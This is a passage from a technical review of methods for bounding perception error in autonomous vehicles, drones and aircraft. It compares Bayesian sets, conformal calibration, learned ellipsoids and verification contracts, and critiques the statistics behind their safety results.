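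The controllers may also differ in how much error they tolerate. A controller that reacts strongly to one wrong offset can leave the lane before the next good estimate, while one that reacts slowly may barely move. This difference is not visible in the drives without correction, because all three controllers failed in every scenario with fog or rain.

A third possibility is that the risk function chose a state on the wrong side of the lane. The car could then leave the lane even if the set contained the true position, so better coverage would not help. Even in clear weather, the correction sometimes caused sharp steering. In one drive with the kinematic controller on the left curve, the set widened where the curve tightened slightly, and the steering command became large for about ten steps. That drive ended safely, but a similar command could be dangerous with a less tolerant controller.

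Two experiments could separate these causes. Measuring coverage separately for each controller's drives would show whether Pure Pursuit visits states where the sets are worse. Feeding the same sequence of errors to all three controllers would show which one tolerates them best. If Pure Pursuit still failed when every set contained the true state, the risk function would be the likely cause.

The number of failures also does not rise steadily as fog and rain get heavier. From the heaviest weather to the clearest, there were 4, 1, 4, 3, 0 and 0 failures. The difference between one failure in nine and four in nine could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The settings also differ in more than fog and rain, since at least one is a late-night scene, and some may be closer to the 20 training settings than others. One drive per scenario is not enough to tell whether the second setting is easier than the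 third and fourth.

### Calibrating whole drives

Engineers can calibrate for a whole drive instead of assuming that separate misses are harmless. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs, and the method enlarges them by a fixed amount learned from about 400 simulated rooms.

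For each room, Dixit and colleagues find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain the chairs from every sampled robot position. They then apply conformal prediction to these enlargements, one per room. With a target of 85%, the enlarged boxes should contain the chairs from all sampled positions in at least 85% of new rooms.

If engineers calibrate a set on drives with the uncorrected controller, the correction changes where the vehicle goes, and the calibration data no longer match its positions. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. Taking the worst case over positions also solves this problem, because their guarantee then applies to all the sampled positions, whatever route the vehicle takes.

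They compared it with conformal calibration that averages over positions as well as rooms. On the real robot, with 30 arrangements of chairs, the results were:

| Calibration | Enlargement | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst position in each room | 0.73 m | 90% |
| Average over positions | 0.02 m | 50% |

The robot still reached its goals with the larger boxes, partly because it combined boxes over time, treating a place as occupied only if every set of boxes so far had included it. This is safe when all the boxes in a room are correct. Miao and colleagues' sets would be dangerous to combine this way if their misses were independent, because 50 sets would all be correct only 1% of the time.

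For car following, a weather setting could take the place of a room, and its score would be the largest error over all distances and lane positions. With 20 settings, the threshold for 95% coverage would be the largest of the 20 scores. The guarantee would require new weather to be exchangeable with the 20 settings, and weather chosen for being extreme is not. Dixit and colleagues also assume that obstacles do not move. In traffic, other drivers react when a car becomes more cautious, which changes the data again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore proposes repeating the calibration after each change to the controller until the sets settle.

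### Missing comparisons

Miao and colleagues compare the corrected car with an uncorrected one and one with perfect perception, but not with one that uses a simpler correction. It is therefore unclear how much the Bayesian network contributed to the 33 recoveries.

An ordinary network trained on the same pairs would be a useful comparison. If fog makes the module consistently overestimate distances, such a network could correct part of the error with a single estimate. A fixed safety margin would be an even simpler comparison. The car could subtract a constant from every estimated distance and slow down on curves, where a margin on lane offset has no obvious direction. Since the delays were nearly the same in all weather, the Bayesian sets may have worked much like a fixed margin.

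Quantile regression could give a lower bound on distance without sampling N sets of weights at each step. Adding a conformal step to the Bayesian set would test Miao and colleagues' explanation of the failures. If widening the sets prevented the failures in most of the 12 scenarios, low coverage was probably the cause. If it made steering worse, the risk function would need work first.

A fair test would tune every method to the same average following distance in clear weather, then count safe drives in fog. It would also need more drives, because if another method recovered the same 33 scenarios and five more, the difference would not be significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test (p = 0.06).

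### Other closed-loop tests

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested Bayesian networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. They trained the networks in CARLA at noon in clear weather, then measured how often the car stayed within safe boundaries on a roundabout in several kinds of weather. The probability of staying within them was 0.91 for the variational network and 0.77 for a network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For a dropout network, it was 0.87 before rain was added and 0.58 afterwards. The wide spread of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network led to more drives outside the boundaries, so approximating the posterior more closely did not make the car safer in this test.

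Michelmore and colleagues also used uncertainty to stop the car. When fewer than 60% of sampled networks agreed closely with the chosen steering angle, the car braked and signalled for a person to take over. In unfamiliar conditions with an obstacle ahead, this raised the probability of a safe drive from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, the car stayed safe and never signalled for a takeover. The result is not comparable with Miao and colleagues' 73%, because stopping for a person to take over is easier than continuing to drive. The network also received the image, so its uncertainty could respond to an unfamiliar scene. Michelmore and colleagues chose the warning thresholds after studying earlier drives towards the obstacle, so the result may be better than it would be for other hazards.

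Michelmore and colleagues' two-sided version of the LearnContract sample-size formula requires 738 independent drives to estimate the probability of a safe drive to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

An agent can still drive badly when it has perfect information about a perception error. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested how reinforcement-learning agents in CARLA follow other cars when some vehicles are removed from their view. An agent trained with correct perception always hit the car in front when that car was invisible. An agent trained with missing vehicles, but not told when they were missing, drove defensively. Another agent received the exact type of error as input. It kept a longer distance when cars ahead were missing and closed the gap when perception was correct, but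 when the errors varied, it finished only 33% of its test drives, and the rest ended in a collision or ran out of time.

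## Flight tests and verification studies with other kinds of set

State sets can be built without Bayesian weights. An ordinary network can output the centre and size of a region directly, or engineers can bound the perception error and then compute everywhere the vehicle could go under that bound. Studies of these methods include real camera data and probabilities for whole runs, which the driving simulations lack.

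### An ellipsoid around a landing pad

Sun and colleagues flew a quadcopter 36 centimetres wide in a room measuring 6 by 6 metres. It had to land on a pad and estimated the pad's position from camera images of a printed marker. Here x is the pad's true position and y is the estimate. The network also receives s, the quadcopter's own position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, which come from an accurate motion-capture system. It returns a centre c and a 3 × 3 matrix C, which define the ellipsoid

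{x : ‖C(x − c)‖ ≤ 1}

The training loss adds a volume penalty, −λ ln det(CᵀC), to the earlier hinge loss, which has margin a and penalizes misses. The engineer does not choose a nominal coverage, so coverage depends indirectly on λ.

A one-dimensional case shows how. Let the set be an interval of half-width r around the estimate, and let u be the error. With a = 1, the hinge loss is |u|/r and the volume penalty is 2λ ln r. The average loss is smallest at

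r = (mean of |u|) / 2λ

For Gaussian errors, λ = 0.204 gives 95% coverage. For Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, the same λ gives 91%. An engineer therefore has to find a suitable λ by trial, whereas quantile regression takes the desired coverage as an input.

Most of the error in this system came from timing. The software uses the quadcopter's pose to convert the camera's estimate to room coordinates, but the image is slightly older than the pose. At 60 frames a second, a lag of one frame moves the estimate by 1.7 centimetres if the quadcopter flies at 1 metre per second. If it turns at 1 radian per second with the pad 2 metres away, the same lag adds 3.3 centimetres. Since the network receives the velocity and rotation rates, it can learn when to shift or enlarge the ellipsoid.

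Sun and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 records with a camera buffer of size 1. They then flew the quadcopter by hand at five buffer sizes, where a larger buffer means older images:

| Camera buffer size | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

They give about 300 measurements for each test, which does not fit the 0.19% rate in the first row. One miss in 300 is 0.33%, while 0.19% is one miss in about 526. Either that test was longer or the rate was calculated differently. If it was one miss in 526 independent measurements, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, so the difference between the first two rows could be chance. The rise to 11% is much too large to be chance.

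Sun and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the ellipsoids were not needlessly large. The rise also shows, on real images, that coverage can fall when a condition the network cannot observe changes. Only the delay changed, while the room, pad and marker stayed the same. Like fog in the car example, the delay causes a conditional shift.

### Ten landings

The ellipsoid determines whether the quadcopter relies on a measurement. If the ellipsoid fits in a box of 10 × 10 × 5 centimetres, the quadcopter flies to a point above its centre, level with its top, and turns off the motors. Otherwise it flies to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measures again.

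If an accepted ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, the motors stop when the pad is in the target region, at most 5 centimetres from the centre along each horizontal axis and between 0 and 5 centimetres below the top.

The quadcopter landed safely in 10 of 10 runs with the learned ellipsoids. The baseline used the same procedure with a fixed ellipsoid of radius 0.1 millimetres, so it treated each first measurement as almost exact. It succeeded in 1 of 10 runs. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). However, a method with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all 10 runs in 5% of experiments.

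The baseline is also weak. The learned ellipsoids helped by making the quadcopter reject its first measurement and take a better one. Since the main error came from motion, a rule to hover briefly and measure again might have worked just as well.

The miss rate that matters for landing is the rate among ellipsoids small enough to accept, because the quadcopter acts only on those. If 10% of ellipsoids were accepted and they accounted for half of all misses, an overall miss rate of 0.19% would mean a rate of 0.95% among accepted ellipsoids. Sun and colleagues do not report this rate or any landings with a longer camera delay. They acknowledge that a new measurement is not always more accurate, so the search for a small ellipsoid is not guaranteed to end.

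### Searching for conditions where safety can be shown

Li and colleagues used their contracts to identify the light and weather in which a system is safe, instead of correcting its estimates in flight. Their algorithm fits a contract M with LearnContract, then computes every state that the aircraft could reach if the perception module returned any output in M(x) at each step. There are three possible results:

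- If all reachable states stay within the required region, the algorithm returns the contract and the range of environments.
- If some leave it, the algorithm splits the set of starting states, removes environments with large perception errors, and fits a new contract.
- If at some time all of them are outside it, the algorithm returns the starting states and environments as a counterexample.

In the landing study, a simulated aircraft descends towards a runway at 10 metres per second on a 3° slope. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them to a position. The environment has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds, the algorithm could show safety for an irregularly shaped range of environments, which excludes most dim settings but keeps some in which the sun makes up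 for weak ambient light.

The drone-racing study uses a simulator built from images of a real laboratory. The drone flies through a series of gates, in varying fog and light, and estimates its position with a particle filter, an algorithm that tracks many candidate positions and keeps those that match the images. In both studies, Li and colleagues then simulated new flights inside and outside the accepted range:

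| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on fitting data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance on new flights, accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights, accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights, rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The search clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. It also found a counterexample for the landing system when the starting altitude could range from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. All 30 simulated flights from the counterexample were unsafe.

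The formal result is weaker than it looks in the table. In the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 outputs fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per flight, so the proof does not explain why these flights were safe. One flight left the computed set of reachable states but stayed within the required region. The flights themselves are better evidence of safety, because 30 safe flights out of 30 show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of flights are safe when starting states and environments are drawn in the same way.

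Conformance was also higher on the new flights than on the fitting data, by 6 percentage points in one study and 21 in the other. The change was favourable, but it shows how much the rate depends on which states are sampled. Li and colleagues state that their guarantee makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in use.

The algorithm is guaranteed to finish only under further assumptions, one of which is that the contract shrinks towards the module's actual output as the range of environments narrows to a single setting. Li and colleagues checked this for the landing system by comparing the contracts after 0, 3 and 6 rounds, and each lay inside the one before it.

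### From staying safe to returning to the path

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) replaces the requirement that the aircraft stay in a safe region with a requirement that it return to the planned path. The method uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the system is from its target. The contract still requires conformance, but correctness now means that V decreases at a minimum rate for every output in the contract. If both conditions hold, the aircraft approaches the target region from any starting state covered by the proof.

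A program divides the state space into small cells and computes an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each one. If the bound is zero or positive in any cell outside the target region, the algorithm narrows the range of environments and fits a new contract, as before. Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to rendered scenes and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. For each dataset, the algorithm found a range of conditions with a stability result.

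The certified convergence rate is very slow for a landing. V is half the squared position error plus terms for orientation, and the target is V ≤ 6.48, which permits a position error of up to 3.6 metres when the orientation is correct. The proof requires V to fall by only 0.001 per second outside the target. An aircraft that starts 10 metres off the path with the correct orientation has V = 50, so it is guaranteed to reach the target only within about 12 hours, while the approach takes about four minutes. The aircraft presumably converges much faster, but the certificate shows only that V does not increase on the way.

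The algorithm still fits the contract the way LearnContract does, with a target conformance below 100%, so the stability theorem has the same gap as the earlier safety proof.

### Error bounds for whole trajectories

Conformal prediction can give a probability for an entire run. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, and then Geng and colleagues in their later extension, use it in four steps:

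1. Divide the state space into regions, using one group of recorded trajectories.
2. For each trajectory in a separate calibration group, record the largest perception error in each region.
3. Give each region a share of the permitted 5% failure rate, and use the conformal ranking on its recorded maxima to set an error bound.
4. Compute all states the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within these bounds.

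The shares add up to 5%, so the probability that an error exceeds its bound anywhere, at any time in the run, is at most 5%. The vehicle therefore stays within the computed states for the whole run with at least 95% probability. This holds even if errors in successive frames are strongly correlated, because each calibration case is a whole trajectory.

Using more regions allows tighter bounds but leaves each region a smaller share of the total allowed failure rate. With seven equal shares, each region can have a failure rate of at most 0.71%, which requires at least 139 calibration trajectories. With 60 regions, the minimum would be 1,199.

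The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimates its position from an image, while the controller receives the true velocity. Waite and colleagues report the greatest width of the computed set of positions over 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long:

| Error bounds | Greatest width |
|---|---|
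| One bound for all positions | 0.939 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |
| Bounds that vary with time instead of position | 0.225 |

Part of the advantage over time-based bounds came from weak tuning of that baseline. Geng and colleagues later tuned it with more data, which reduced its width to 0.177. The seven regions still gave a smaller set, but the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48. The bounds held throughout the run in 95.2% of 2,000 test trajectories, in line with the 95% target.

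Geng and colleagues also tested a one-tenth-scale model of a racing car that uses laser measurements to drive round a corner. With nine regions, they showed with 95% confidence that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls. The best time-based bounds gave a distance of 19.99 centimetres, and the total area of the reachable states was nearly the same. Position-dependent bounds therefore helped much less here. The analysis covers 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, and took 212 hours, so it is too slow to run while a car is driving.

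For Mountain Car, the perception network was trained on sharp images with varying contrast and then tested on blurred ones, which both papers describe as distribution shift. The calibration trajectories had the same blur as the test trajectories, so there was no shift between calibration and testing, and the 95% guarantee does not cover a stronger blur that appears after calibration. The guarantee also requires the controller and the distribution of starting states to stay the same. Waite and colleagues leave changes of controller and the step from simulation to a real vehicle to future work.

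These bounds could also produce state sets at runtime, although neither paper uses them that way. Suppose the error is at most 1 metre for true distances below 25 metres and at most 5 metres beyond that. If the reading is 24 metres, the tighter bound allows true distances from 23 to 25 metres and the looser one allows 25 to 29 metres, so the state set runs from 23 to 29 metres. If all the error bounds hold during a run, every state set in that run contains the true state, so a 95% guarantee for the bounds also applies to all the sets jointly. However, a controller that acted on these sets would cause the closed-loop distribution shift that Dixit and colleagues describe.

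### Detectors that sometimes miss the obstacle

Set-valued contracts work poorly for a detector that can miss an obstacle at any distance. M(x) then has to include "no obstacle" for every x, so correctness requires the car to be safe even if it never detects anything. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by bounding how often the detector returns each output.

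Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when a neural network detects it. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. The interval describes the average over the bin, so they widen it on both sides by an estimate of how much the probability changes within the bin. A program then finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop consistent with all the intervals.

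In a synthetic test, the detection probability was 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. The confidence interval for a bin from 30 to 40 metres therefore has to be widened by 24 percentage points on each side, and the interval for a bin half as wide, centred on 35 metres, by about 12. Narrower bins need less of this widening, but they contain less data, so their confidence intervals start out wider.

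The theorem states that the true probability of a safe stop lies in the computed range at a confidence level the engineer chooses. For 95% confidence overall with 42 bins, each bin's interval needs 99.88% confidence. The theorem assumes that the widening is at least as large as the true change within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate this change with logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve and would miss a sudden drop in detection at one distance.

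They tested the method in CARLA with the YOLO11 detector. For the model, they recorded 181,000 detections and misses in 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran 500 braking tests from a distance of 50 metres at 20 metres per second, and 330 ended in a crash. This gave a 34% probability of a safe stop, with a 95% interval of 30–38%. The computed range contained this interval for every bin width they tried. The range from a model that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never contained it, and the range from a model without the extra widening contained it only for narrow bins.

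The successful prediction at a higher speed is encouraging, but the model assumes that detection depends only on the current distance, not on the outcomes of the last few frames. The confidence intervals also treat frames as independent. If the frames are spread evenly over 42 bins, each drive contributes about nine frames to a bin. With a correlation of 0.3 between those frames, the intervals should be about 1.8 times as wide.

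The guarantee covers only the conditions in which the engineers collected the data. Suppose fog moves the synthetic detection curve 10 metres closer to the car, so that the detection probability at 30 metres falls from 62% to 38%. The new value is below the widened interval for a 5-metre bin centred on that distance, which runs from about 50% to 74% before the small allowance for sampling error. The computed range could then be much too optimistic.

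### Gains and losses compared with a Bayesian set

None of these studies compares its method with a Bayesian network. Sun and colleagues compare with a tiny fixed ellipsoid, Geng and colleagues with time-based conformal bounds, and Cleaveland and colleagues with simpler estimates of the detection rate. The published miss rates are also not enough to rank the methods, because the 0.19% on the quadcopter and the 8.8% in CARLA come from different sensors, tasks and changes in conditions, and the sets may differ greatly in width.

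The other methods have some advantages. The trajectory bounds of Geng and colleagues have a stated confidence for a whole run, which neither the Bayesian construction nor its 91.2% coverage provides. The verification methods follow the effect of an error through the controller, so they can distinguish a harmless miss from one that leads to a crash. The ellipsoid network is fast, with one evaluation taking about 3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. A Bayesian set of 100 samples needs 100 evaluations, though many can run in parallel.

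An ellipsoid is a single piece, so it has the same difficulty with two separate distances as a single Gaussian. A contract from x to y can have a preimage in two pieces, but finding it may require searching through the possible states. This search is easy for one distance, but with ten values for each of the 12 state variables in drone racing, there would be a trillion combinations to check. Li and colleagues identify computing preimages as the main obstacle to using their contracts at runtime. A Bayesian network avoids this search because it returns states directly.

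A Bayesian network can also widen its set for an unfamiliar input. An ellipsoid network is not trained to do this, and conformal bounds stay fixed after calibration. This advantage might not help with the camera delay, because the delay is not an input to the network.

For a fair comparison on the quadcopter data, engineers could train a Bayesian network with a noise output on the same 5,000 records, adjust its sets and the ellipsoids to the same coverage at buffer size 1, and compare miss rates and volumes at sizes 2 to 5. Both networks would receive s and y but not the delay. If the Bayesian sets grew with the delay and the ellipsoids did not, that would be the first direct evidence that Bayesian weights improve coverage under a shift in a perception system of this kind.
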